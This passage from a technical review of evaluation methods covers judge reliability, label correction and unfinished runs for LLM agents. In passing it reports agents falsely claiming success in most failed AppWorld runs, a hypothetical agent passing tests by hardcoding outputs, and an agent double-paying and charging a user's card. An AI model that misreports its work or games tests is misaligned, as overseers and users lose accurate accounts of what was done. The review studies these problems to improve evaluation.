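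Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers to test which automatic judges are reliable. The language-model judges agreed best with the human labels. Most of the overlap and similarity measures agreed poorly, and some of the usual thresholds gave no agreement beyond chance because they put nearly all answers in the same class. The best threshold also varied with the task and with how wordy the model was. ROUGE-L becomes independent of answer length if it counts only the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, but then a model can score well by listing several answers.

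Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language model as the judge and checking its labels against human judgments on each new task. Their evidence covers only questions with a single short answer. They also warn that a language-model judge could share other biases with an estimator, especially if the same model is used for both. For example, a judge might prefer a certain writing style, and stated confidence might depend on the same style.

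The tools inside an estimator can be another source of shared bias. Semantic entropy, for instance, has to determine whether two sampled answers mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs. A model trained to detect when one sentence implies another gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths. A general sentence encoder gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Evaluators also use such encoders to grade answers. If the same encoder compares the samples and grades the answer, it could count "Madrid" as agreeing with "Paris" and also as correct. A wrong model would then appear both confident and correct.

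Estimators that learn from a judge's labels almost inevitably learn the judge's bias. A probe trained on a judge's verdicts learns to predict the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts, and both raise the probe's score when the same judge labels the test set. Curves fitted to recalibrate an agent's stated confidence have the same problem whenever one faulty judge supplies the labels for both fitting and testing.

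### How the two kinds of judge error trade off

A judge can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Ilia and Aziz studied how these errors affect the comparison of estimators. They had four small Llama and Qwen models answer three groups of 100 trivia questions, which gave 12 combinations of model and question group. A person labelled every answer. They then ranked seven estimators by AUROC, once with the human labels and once with the labels from each of many automated judges.

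They sorted the judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. The table averages their results over the 12 combinations. The top row gives AUROC with human labels, and the other rows show how much it changed with automated labels.

| Labels | Best estimator | Middle estimator | Worst estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
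| Human | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Good judges (F1 above 0.7) | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Medium judges (0.3 to 0.7) | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Bad judges (below 0.3) | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

The good judges' errors had roughly the effect expected of errors unrelated to confidence. They moved the best estimator's AUROC a little closer to 0.5 and barely changed the worst estimator's. The bad judges raised one estimator from 0.58 to 0.70, which unrelated errors could not do, so their mistakes must have been related to confidence or have left very few answers to compare. In the most extreme case, entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B on one question group, the lowest of the seven estimators. With the bad judges' labels, its AUROC averaged 0.96 and it usually ranked first.

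Each combination had only 100 answers, and a bad judge may accept only a few of them, so some of the largest changes are probably noise. Picking the best of seven estimators on 100 answers also slightly overstates its lead. But Ilia and Aziz saw similar patterns when they resampled the questions and when they used a second person's labels for two of the combinations.

The judge's errors lower a good estimator's score more than a poor one's, because a good estimator gives most right answers high confidence and most wrong ones low confidence. A right answer that the judge rejects then looks like a failure with high confidence, and a wrong answer that it accepts looks like a success with low confidence. If an estimator's confidences are close to random, the errors add about as many correctly ranked pairs as they remove.

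The harm from each kind of judging error depends on how confident the estimator was in the misjudged answers. If a judge accepts wrong answers that the estimator was confident in, the estimator scores better than it should, which can offset the penalty for right answers that the judge rejects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the three best judges were a lenient version of ROUGE-L, Llama-3.1-8B itself and GPT-5.4-mini, all with similar F1. ROUGE-L seemed to penalise stated confidence more than the two language models did, while GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalise whole-answer probability more than ROUGE-L did. For semantic entropy, ROUGE-L's two kinds of error roughly cancelled. These patterns are only suggestive, because Ilia and Aziz read them off scatter plots rather than measuring them.

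There is firmer evidence for the practical consequence, which is that a high F1 is not enough to show that a judge is fit for comparing estimators. Among judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of estimators much better than others. This can happen because F1 depends on how many errors of each kind a judge makes, not on where those errors fall.

### Test suites, scripts and judge agents

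For agents, the judge is often a test suite or a script that inspects a database. Such a judge ignores how the agent words its answer, so answer length is less of a problem, but it can still be wrong. A test suite may reject a correct bug fix because it requires an error message with exact wording, or accept a bad fix that breaks something no test covers.

These errors repeat across runs of the same task. If a test rejects every correct fix, it mislabels every successful run, and extra runs don't average the error out. An estimator that correctly gives those runs a high probability of success then looks overconfident. Pooling runs from different tasks also gives a higher AUROC to an estimator that has learned to recognise tasks with broken tests. Comparing only runs of the same task removes that advantage, because a task whose runs are all marked as failures has no success to compare with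 a failure.

For *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark for judges of agents, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took office tasks from an existing collection whose scripts compare the agent's file with a reference file. They inspected every run of these tasks by hand because the scripts can miss details and unusual cases. They also verified the labels from another collection's scripts, which check files and databases.

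*AJ-Bench* tests whether one agent can judge another's work. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs, in which agents searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. A plain language-model judge reads a record of the run, while a judge agent can also open the final file, query the database or search the web before it decides.

| Judge | F1 from reading only | F1 with tools |
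|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.75 | not tested |

Tools helped most on tasks where the record of a run contains the least information about the result. On presentation slides, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.76, but on one kind of database task it rose by only 0.02. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini did better with medium effort than with low or high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same with and without extended reasoning. Shi and colleagues write that their judge agents consistently beat the leading plain judges, but GPT-5-mini with tools still scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro without them.

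These scores are weaker than they look, because a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a set where half of the runs succeed. Several plain judges scored below that overall, including GPT-5 at 0.61. All the judges in the table date from 2025, so newer models may do better. F1 also doesn't give the shares a and b, which an evaluator needs to work out how far a judge would lower an estimator's AUROC.

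Shi and colleagues labeled 27 of the benchmark's search runs by majority vote of six language models. One of the six, GPT-5, was also one of the judges they tested against those labels. This overlap probably has little effect on GPT-5's overall score, but it introduces the same kind of shared error that distorts comparisons of estimators.

### Runs that pass the check and still do harm

A script can correctly grade everything it checks and still miss what matters to the user. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) graded every run twice in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps for tasks such as payments, e-mail and shopping. AppWorld's script checked the final state of the databases. A second program searched the databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages for seven kinds of failure.

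They also added hazards to the tasks, such as a message from a friend asking for a different payment, or an error that left it unclear whether a payment had gone through. The average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when tasks had up to four hazards at once.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. On one attempt, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven coworkers. On another, it sent the money again without looking. Alex received $400, the balance ran out, and the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. Both attempts passed all eleven of the original script's checks, which cover who received money and whether each payment was $200.

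Under the original script, Y is 1 in both runs. An estimator that lowered its confidence after the blind second payment would therefore score worse, even though a user would want that warning.

Lia and Dipta don't report the overall share of runs that both passed and received a flag, but their averages imply a minimum. When the only hazard was the ambiguous error, 56.6% of runs passed and 49.7% received a flag for mishandling it. These add up to 106.3%, so at least 6% of runs did both. Many of the flags were for harmless mistakes, because the app refused the repeated call in about half of the flagged runs. The call took effect twice in 41% of them. The two graders therefore disagreed on at least 6% of runs, but the share with wrong labels could be smaller.

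The second grader may also make mistakes. It classified all 21 scripted test runs correctly, but with so few tests, an error rate of up to about 13% is still possible. Two language-model judges that read whole runs agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts, which is better evidence that it is accurate.

The study also shows why a judge should not rely on the agent's own report. Among runs that failed the original check, the agent's final message claimed success in 81% on the unaltered tasks, averaged over the models, and in 88% when all the hazards were present. A judge that believed these messages would reject only about one in five failed runs on the unaltered tasks, and one in eight with all the hazards. An agent that wrongly reports success will probably also state high confidence. The judge would then accept the runs where stated confidence is most wrong, which would hide the agent's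 overconfidence. None of these experiments measured that effect, but it follows from the same logic as the length bias.

### Whether cheating counts as success

Some labels depend on what the evaluator means by success. For example, if success means passing a test suite, a software agent can succeed by writing the expected outputs into the program instead of fixing the bug.

Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 pass with a real fix, 10 pass by cheating and 40 fail. One estimator gives a confidence of 0.9 to every run that will pass and 0.2 to the rest. Another gives 0.9 only to runs with a real fix and 0.2 to the rest.

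| Cheating counts as | Success rate | AUROC, predicts passing | AUROC, predicts a real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Failure | 50% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Neither (runs dropped) | 56% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each estimator is perfect for its own definition of success, and collecting more data would not show which is better. The software's owner wants to know whether the bug is gone, so they need the definition that counts cheating as failure. Someone who wants to predict a benchmark score needs the one that counts it as success. Dropping the doubtful runs removes the only runs on which the two estimators differ, so it is not a neutral choice.

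Cheating can be labeled as failure only if it is detected, and the test suite can't detect it. A second judge has to read the code or the log, and that judge will make errors of its own. The double payment to Alex is a milder case of an uncertain label. The run succeeded if the task was only to get $200 to each coworker, but failed if the task included not losing the user's money. Lia and Dipta cite an audit that found an older and more obvious error, in which a benchmark counted empty responses as successes.

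### Correcting the success rate

The basic remedy is for people to label a sample of runs that the judge has also labelled. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and these can correct the observed success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

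If a judge accepts 90% of successful runs (a sensitivity of 0.9), rejects 80% of failed runs (a specificity of 0.8), and accepts 60% of runs overall, the corrected success rate is (0.60 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 0.57. As a check, 90% of the 57% that succeeded plus 20% of the 43% that failed is about 60%. This judge's acceptance rate is too high for agents that succeed less than two-thirds of the time and too low for agents that succeed more often, and the error grows as the success rate moves away from two-thirds.

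The correction adds uncertainty because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. In this example, with 100 human-checked successes, 100 human-checked failures and an unlimited number of judged runs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Human labels on 200 randomly chosen runs would give the same precision without a judge. If the sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points, and the judge would be worth using. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of human labels between successes and failures. They start with about ten of each, then label more of whichever contributes more to the uncertainty.

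An evaluator can reuse the formula on new runs with a different success rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In mathematics, one judge scored 0.64 on Gemma's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's, but in biology it scored 0.18 and 0.53.

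Differences of this size can make a corrected comparison less accurate than an uncorrected one. Suppose two agents both succeed 57% of the time, but the second writes more persuasive reports, so the judge's specificity is 0.8 on the first agent's runs and 0.6 on the second's. The judge accepts 60% of the first agent's runs and 69% of the second's. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.8 gives 57% and 69%, which widens the false gap from 9 points to 12. In one of Fiedler's real comparisons, using a shared correction led to the confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

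Collecting separate human labels for each agent avoids this problem. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable with weak judges. PPI++ takes the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on the sample and on all runs. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type become biased when the sample differs from the runs under test. The safer method therefore depends on whether the judge's accuracy or the mix of runs is more likely to change.

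Using several judges is cheaper than using people. If three judges err independently, each on 20% of runs, their majority vote is wrong on about 10%. But judges that all rely on the agent's final message will make the same mistakes, so a vote among them changes little. Human labels aren't perfect either. For the two combinations that two people labelled, Ilia and Aziz measured agreement beyond chance at 0.88 on ordinary questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones, where 1 means complete agreement.

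### Why this does not repair AUROC or calibration

The correction adjusts the overall success rate, from 60% to 57% in the example, but it doesn't identify the mislabelled runs, so each run keeps its original label. AUROC and calibration depend on these individual labels, so they stay as wrong as before.

If the label errors are unrelated to confidence, an evaluator can correct for them with a formula. For example, when a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, dividing the difference between the observed AUROC and 0.5 by 0.7 corrects an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.80. This multiplies the difference by the same factor for every estimator, so it never changes their ranking. When the errors depend on confidence, the ranking may be wrong and the formula no longer applies.

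Correcting for a judge's overall sensitivity and specificity can also give misleading calibration results if those rates vary with the agent's confidence. An evaluator could apply the correction to each bin of forecasts separately. For example, if the judge marked 83% of runs as successes at a forecast of 0.9, the correction would give the true rate of 90%. But suppose the agent is persuasive when it is confident, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.6 in one of the upper bins. If half of the runs in that bin really succeed, the judge accepts 65% of them, and the same correction gives 64%. A forecast of 0.64 would then seem calibrated when it is 14 points too high. Measuring sensitivity and specificity in each of ten bins, with 200 human labels per bin, would take 2,000 labels.

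An evaluator can avoid the judge by computing the metrics only on the human-labelled runs. With 100 such runs, half of them successes, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06. This is precise enough to identify a useless estimator but not to rank good ones.

The sample can also show whether the judge's errors are related to an estimator's confidence. Ilia and Aziz recommend checking whether the judge ranks the estimators being compared in the same order as human labels do. A more direct test is to take the runs that people marked as failures and check whether those the judge wrongly accepted had higher confidence than those it rejected. The evaluator has to repeat this for each estimator and do the equivalent for the successes, but can reuse the same labels. With 100 human-checked failures and a judge specificity of 0.8, the test compares 20 wrongly accepted runs with 80 rejected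 ones, and the resulting AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07. A test of this size can detect a strong link between the judge's errors and an estimator's confidence, but will often miss a weak one.

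## Unfinished runs and the choice of which runs to count

Some runs end without an outcome to label. A run may reach a limit on steps or cost, the agent may write output that the surrounding program can't read, or a tool may crash. A monitor may also stop a run that seems to be going badly. Statisticians call a run censored if something external ends it before its outcome is settled.

Raghu and colleagues recorded how every run ended in their experiments with the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), which scores the forecast at each step.

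| Benchmark | Step limit | Runs | Outcome known | Reached the limit | Malformed output | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 16 | 2,290 | 2,229 | 59 | 2 | 0 |
| τ²-Bench | 50 | 278 | 201 | 1 | 0 | 76 |
| HotpotQA | 7 | 2,000 | 1,529 | 458 | 13 | 0 |
| WebShop | 30 | 500 | 163 | 145 | 192 | 0 |

The recalibration experiment on τ²-Bench used only the 201 runs with known outcomes and left out the other 28%. The comparison of estimators on HotpotQA left out 24%. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, the same rule would leave out two-thirds.

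### Good on which runs?

Dropping unfinished runs limits the evaluation to how good an estimate is on runs that finish. Suppose an agent starts 100 runs, of which 60 finish and succeed, 20 finish and fail, and 20 loop until they reach the step limit. One estimator gives the looping runs a 0.1 chance of success and all others 0.75. Another gives every run 0.75. The two estimators give identical estimates on the 80 runs that finish, so dropping the other 20 hides the difference between them.

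On the 80 finished runs, the two estimators give the same forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.188. Counting the other 20 runs as failures changes the scores to 0.152 for the first estimator and 0.263 for the second. Dropping the unfinished runs gives the first estimator no credit for recognising that a run is stuck, which may be the most useful thing it can do on a long task. A user also cannot limit the estimator to runs that finish, because nobody knows in advance which ones will.

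### The WebShop runs

Raghu and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on WebShop. They excluded the 192 runs with malformed output, which left 163 finished runs and 145 that reached the 30-step limit. The finished runs averaged 9.88 steps and the unfinished ones 30.0. Raghu and colleagues take this as a sign that the unfinished tasks were harder. That is plausible, but the 30.0 average is weak evidence for it, because every run that reaches the limit has 30 steps. The agent's mean confidence differed by only 0.007 between the two groups.

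After recalibration, the agent's stated confidence had a log TPS of −0.816 nats on the finished runs. When the evaluators added the 145 unfinished runs and scored them as failures, the log TPS rose to −0.657, a difference of 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188).

The runs and the forecasts were the same, so neither the agent nor its estimates had improved. The recalibrated confidences averaged 0.38, and a forecast of 0.38 scores −0.48 when a run counts as a failure. Adding 145 runs that score about −0.48 to a group that averaged −0.816 raises the average. A constant forecast gained slightly more, 0.162 nats, without using any information about the runs.

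The scores of that constant forecast also explain why the first result was so poor. They match a constant of 0.383 and 118 successes, which gives three different success rates for one agent:

| Runs counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 163 finished runs | 118 | 72% |
| 308 runs, with those at the limit as failures | 118 | 38% |
| All 500 runs, with malformed ones also as failures | 118 | 24% |

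So the constant had already been fitted with runs at the limit counted as failures, and the recalibrated confidences had nearly the same average. On the finished runs, where 72% succeeded, forecasts near 0.38 were much too low and scored worse than a constant 0.5 would have. A constant of 0.72, fitted to the finished runs, would instead have scored worse when the unfinished runs were added, falling from −0.59 to −0.92. Whether adding unfinished runs raises or lowers the score therefore depends on which runs the forecasts were fitted to.

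Comparing estimators on the same runs is more informative than the shift. Stated confidence beat the constant forecast by 0.012 nats on the finished runs and by 0.009 on all 308. With weights that halve at each step, a lead of 0.008 became a deficit of 0.0025. These differences are tiny, but they show that the choice of runs can reverse a close comparison.

The score of one estimator, the average token probability of the agent's full output, changed much more, falling from −2.53 to −4.59. The estimator's recalibrated forecasts averaged 0.70, and a forecast of 0.70 incurs a log loss of only 1.20 nats when a run fails. A drop this large is possible only if many forecasts were close to 1, so the rule for clipping extreme forecasts probably determined most of its size.

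### Scoring a run whose outcome is unknown

Scoring unfinished runs as failures is a simplified form of a more exact method. Let Z be the step at which a run stops and q_Z the chance that it would have succeeded if it had continued from there. The censored form of TPS scores each forecast F_t as both a success and a failure, and weights the two scores:

q_Z · S(F_t, success) + (1 − q_Z) · S(F_t, failure)

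This is the average score that the forecast would get if we continued the run many times from its last prefix. Honest forecasts therefore still have the best expected score at every step up to Z. The score can't test forecasts for later steps, because the estimator never made them.

Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 at some step, and its run later stops at a point where q_Z is 0.2. The exact log score is 0.2 × ln 0.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.1 = −1.86. If the evaluator doesn't know q_Z and assumes it is zero, as Raghu and colleagues do on WebShop, the score is ln 0.1 = −2.30. The table adds two lower forecasts for the same run.

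| Forecast | Score with q_Z = 0.2 | Score with q_Z assumed to be 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.86 | −2.30 |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| 0.01 | −0.93 | −0.01 |

Assuming that q_Z is zero makes high forecasts look worse than they are and low forecasts look better. Of the three forecasts, 0.2 has the best exact score, but 0.01 scores best under this assumption. An estimator can therefore improve its score by giving a very low forecast to any run that might reach the limit.

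Raghu and colleagues checked this on finished runs by hiding the outcomes of 75% of them and scoring those runs as failures. The score of the recalibrated confidences fell by 0.675 nats on StrategyQA, where most runs succeed and forecasts are high, and rose by 0.303 nats on τ²-Bench, where forecasts are mostly below 0.5. Part of any such rise comes from cutting the runs short, because every step adds a negative number to the log score.

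### Continuing from the stopping point

An evaluator can estimate q_Z by restarting the agent from the last prefix several times and counting the successes. Raghu and colleagues did this for 100 HotpotQA runs that had reached the seven-step limit, with up to ten continuations each. They kept the 87 runs for which at least five continuations gave a usable outcome.

The average q_Z was 0.240 (95% interval 0.152 to 0.327), but the runs fell mostly into two groups. In 68% of the runs, no continuation succeeded, while in 23% more than half did. If these runs are typical, the agent's success rate on HotpotQA is 58% among finished runs, 45% if every run at the limit counts as a failure, and about 50% if those runs are allowed to continue.

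Measuring q_Z also changed which recalibrated estimator did best on these prefixes.

| Forecast | Log TPS, q_Z assumed to be 0 | Log TPS, q_Z measured |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, full output | −0.437 | −0.598 |
| Token probability, full output | −0.452 | −0.598 |
| Stated confidence | −0.469 | −0.574 |
| Base rate | −0.596 | −0.645 |

Stated confidence ranks third when q_Z is assumed to be zero and first with measured values, so an evaluator who made that assumption would have chosen a different estimate. However, with only 87 prefixes, gaps of two or three hundredths of a nat could be noise.

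The method may need fewer than ten continuations per run. With ten, the standard error of a single run's q_Z can be up to 0.16, but the score is linear in q_Z, so these errors cancel on average. Using one continuation per run, which is the same as letting each run finish, would give the same expected score with more noise.

Where the environment can't be restarted, an evaluator can train a model to predict q_Z from the stopped prefix. Raghu and colleagues warn that this model must be separate from the estimator under test, because otherwise the estimator would help produce the labels used to score it. The model also needs long runs in its training data. WebShop runs that finish after about ten steps, for example, provide little evidence about how a run still going after 30 will end.

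### When a monitor stops the run

Raghu and colleagues' theorem for the exact score relies on two assumptions. The first is that, for a given task, when a run is stopped from outside is unrelated to when it would have ended by itself. The second is that, once the whole prefix is known, knowing that the run was stopped gives no further information about whether it would have succeeded. A step limit fixed in advance satisfies the first assumption because it is the same for every run. It also satisfies the second if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run.

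A monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail breaks the first assumption. It may also break the second, depending on what information it uses. If it uses only the recorded prefix, stopped and unstopped runs with the same prefix would have the same chance of success if continued. An evaluator can then switch the monitor off, continue from the prefix and measure q_Z as before. The proof of the exact score uses only the second assumption. But if an employee stops a booking because the customer has phoned to complain, the reason is missing from the record. Continuing from that record with a simulated customer would overestimate the run's chance of success.

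When a monitor stops runs, it is circular to assume that q_Z is zero, because this assumes that every stop was correct. Suppose a monitor stops 30 runs, 12 of which would have succeeded. Counting all 30 as failures hides the 12 mistaken stops, and a monitor that stopped 30 runs at random would look just as accurate. Lin and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to disable any stopping rule that the estimator controls, or to correct for the runs that the rule removes.

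A stopping rule can cause this problem even if it doesn't predict failure. The controller in *TokenCast* (2026) stops a run when the tokens used so far plus a forecast of the tokens still needed exceed a budget. If the runs that need the most tokens are also more likely to fail, the stops are related to success even though the controller never estimates it. The paper tests the controller by replaying 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on software tasks. Replaying recorded runs avoids missing outcomes, because an evaluator can look up what happened in each run after the point where the controller would have stopped it.

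### Is the limit part of the task?

On one view, a run that reaches its limit has no missing outcome, because it was supposed to succeed within 30 steps and didn't. A company that allows its agent 30 steps before a person takes over gains nothing from a booking that the agent would have completed at step 40. Counting the run as a failure also requires no continuations and no assumptions about q_Z. Lin and colleagues counted 12 of their 300 HotpotQA runs as failures because those runs never gave an answer.

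The opposing view is that the step limit only reflects the experimenter's budget and is often arbitrary. Raghu and colleagues chose limits of 7, 16, 30 and 50 steps to suit the difficulty of each benchmark, while Lin and colleagues allowed six steps on HotpotQA. Nothing about the questions makes six or seven steps the right limit, and a customer may be willing to wait 40 steps for an answer.

The choice of limit can also change which agent looks best. *SceneActBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on 3D scenes, scores the same runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Raising the limit from 10 to 150 steps increased overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the system, and changed the order of the systems. Scores rose by 51.3 points on average for camera tasks but hardly changed for tasks with jointed objects.

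If the step limit is part of the task, F_t should be the chance of success within the remaining steps. Otherwise, it should be the chance of success if the agent may continue past the limit. Suppose a shopping agent has found the right item at step 28 of 30 but needs four more clicks to buy it. F_t should be 0 if the limit is part of the task and perhaps 0.9 if it isn't.

Raghu and colleagues prove that scoring every unfinished run as a failure is strictly proper for the chance that a run finishes before the limit and succeeds. They present this as a drawback, because the score then has the wrong target unless q_Z is zero. But if the limit is part of the task, that chance is exactly what F_t should be, so the "simple" score involves no approximation and −0.657 is the relevant WebShop result. Otherwise, neither −0.657 nor −0.816 measures the right thing, and the evaluator needs continuations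 of the unfinished runs.

The agent should be asked to predict the same event that the evaluator scores. On WebShop, the agent had to state the probability that the task would "eventually" be solved, and its instructions didn't mention the 30-step limit. A confidence of 0.9 at step 28 could therefore be reasonable for eventual success but far too high for success by step 30.

Some of the late overconfidence in earlier results may come from this mismatch. At step 6 of Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, forecasts were 0.32 too high on average. Only 15 runs reached that step, probably including all 12 that never gave an answer. If 24% of those 12 would have succeeded with more steps, as in Raghu and colleagues' continuations, the gap would shrink to about 0.13. The two studies used different models and search tools, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an agent can look badly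 overconfident because nobody told it when it would have to stop.

Both views need a limit. An agent can keep going in circles forever, so "eventually" has no clear meaning without one, and continuations have to stop somewhere too. Unfinished runs are failures if the experiment uses the limit the agent will have when people rely on its forecasts. If the experiment's limit is shorter, their outcomes are unknown. An evaluator who isn't sure which limit the agent will have should set a long one, because the records can later be scored at any shorter limit, as in *SceneActBench*. This works only if the agent doesn't know the limit, since an agent that expects to be cut off may hurry.

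### Malformed output and killed processes

The 192 WebShop runs with malformed output were the largest of the three groups. At each step, the program gave the agent up to two chances to repair its output before ending the run. Raghu and colleagues argue that they can't treat these runs like those that reached the limit, because malformed output is a sign that the agent was struggling. That is a good reason not to treat the stops as unrelated to success, but excluding the runs limits the results to runs in which the agent kept to the required format.

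As a check, they added the 192 runs and scored them like those at the limit, which raised the result by about 0.04 nats. They describe their smaller sample as the conservative choice. Like the earlier rise of 0.159, the size of this shift is hard to interpret because it depends on both the quality of the forecasts and the number of assumed failures. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts gave any warning of malformed output.

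For someone using the agent, a run that ends in unreadable output has usually failed. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the deployed agent will run in the same program with the same two repair attempts. If a better program would have read the output, the experimental setup caused the failure, and the run could be continued from that output.

Crashes need the same care, because the agent may have caused them. Shen and colleagues excluded and reran 178 continuations in which the system had killed a process. Most came from a single task in which a natural but wrong fix contains an endless loop. Rerunning them replaces failures caused by that fix with new attempts that may succeed, so it can only raise the measured chance of success. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and report the counts. A network failure unrelated to the agent's actions is a much better reason to repeat a run.

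### Methods from survival analysis

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a trial early. When the decision to stop a run depends on how it is going, Raghu and colleagues suggest using inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, a method from survival analysis. If half of the runs of a certain kind were stopped early, each finished run of that kind counts twice, once for itself and once for a stopped run.

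This requires an estimate of each run's chance of not being stopped. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026), a paper on comparing medical forecasts, states the usual conditions. Given the recorded features, the time of stopping must be independent of the time of the event, and the chance of not being stopped must stay above zero. The paper raises any estimated chance below 0.02 to 0.02, so no case gets a weight above 50, but warns that this does not protect against a wrong model of stopping. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) gives a step-by-step version in which the chance of stopping may depend on the whole recorded history.

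A fixed step limit violates the second condition. If every run stops at step 30, a run that needs 40 steps cannot finish, and no finished run can represent it. A monitor that stops every run with a forecast below 0.3 has the same effect, because their eventual outcomes are never observed. Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a model of the outcome, and can be correct if either the weights or the model is correct. But if no runs of the relevant kind finish, these methods depend entirely on the outcome model.

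Other survival methods predict when something happens, not whether a run succeeds. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studies how long agents wait before making a claim that ends their run, with a limit of 20 steps. One of its measures is the average number of steps before the claim, counting 20 for an agent that never makes one. Calculating this average requires no guess about what happens after step 20. But a forecast of timing can't replace F_t, because a run can end quickly in either success or failure.

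Experimenters can satisfy the conditions by choosing the limits at random. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), the researchers decide how many samples to draw for each prompt, so they know the chance of stopping without having to estimate it. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) also spreads a fixed budget of time limits across tasks to predict how many steps a software agent will need.

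The same idea would work for success forecasts. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the chance of success within 100 steps but can't give every run that many. A random 20% of the runs get a limit of 100 steps and the rest get 30, so the average limit is only 44. Runs that end by step 30 count once. Runs still going after step 30 count five times if they have the longer limit and are left out otherwise. This makes the estimate less precise. If 145 of 308 runs passed step 30, as on WebShop, the result for long runs would rest on only the 29 or so that continued to an outcome.

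## A protocol for a careful evaluation

An evaluator can prevent most of these faults cheaply before the first run but can fix few afterwards. The hypothetical study below shows the order of the steps. The booking company wants to compare two estimators, the agent's stated confidence and the entropy of its actions. It has 200 booking requests and can run the agent five times on each. Each run costs $2, and staff time costs $30 an hour.

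### The decision and the forecast

The company first writes down how it will use the forecast. After step 5, a program will pass the booking to a person if the forecast is below 2/3. An error costs $300 and staff help costs $100, so 2/3 is the break-even point if the person always gets the booking right.

For this use, the forecast at step 5 matters most. It has to be a probability, because the program compares it with 2/3. It should also reflect more than how difficult the request is, since the company could judge that without paying for a run.

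Next, the company defines F_t as the probability that this agent, working without human help, will complete the booking within 30 steps, given everything in the run up to step t. The prompt for stated confidence uses the same words, including the 30-step limit. The company will have to convert entropy to a probability before using it as an estimate of F_t.

### The runs and their endings

The company fixes the model version, prompt, temperature, tools, simulated customer and 30-step limit. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an ICLR 2026 paper, also lists hardware and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation between runs. The company therefore runs the requests in random order, so that a change in the model provider's service halfway through doesn't mainly affect certain kinds of request.

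Both estimators score the same 1,000 runs. The company asks for stated confidence in a separate call and keeps the answer out of the agent's history, because asking can change how the agent behaves. It also switches off the rule that passes bookings to staff, and it tests its prompts on 20 other requests.

Before the first run, the company writes a rule for each way a run can end. The deployed agent will have the same 30-step limit and the same program around it, so runs that reach the limit or end in malformed output count as failures. The company repeats a run after a network outage but not after a crash that the agent caused.

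If the deployed agent will be allowed 60 steps, the outcomes of runs stopped at step 30 are unknown. Raghu and colleagues suggest continuing some of these runs and training a separate model on the results to estimate the chance of success for the rest. Some continuations will also end without a clear outcome. Raghu and colleagues counted such runs first as failures and then as successes, and their correction to the score had the same sign both times.

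### Checking the labels

A script labels the runs by inspecting the final database. To test the script, staff check one randomly chosen run per request without seeing the forecasts. At ten minutes per run, this takes 33 hours and costs $1,000.

Suppose the script accepted 120 of these runs, four of them wrongly, and rejected 80, six of them wrongly. If the errors were unrelated to confidence, they would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.77. Ten errors are too few to show whether they are related to confidence, and the company must report this limitation with the result.

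A script's faults tend to repeat, so staff also check the other four runs of the ten affected requests. The company then corrects the script and relabels all 1,000 runs before computing any scores. The new labels are 600 successes and 400 failures. Of the failures, 40 reached the step limit and 20 ended in malformed output.

### The primary score and the baselines

The company uses the Brier score at step 5, after recalibration, as its primary score. It chooses a proper score over the cost at a threshold of 2/3 because the threshold will change as fares and staff costs change. Every run in the study lasts at least five steps, so the comparison includes all of them.

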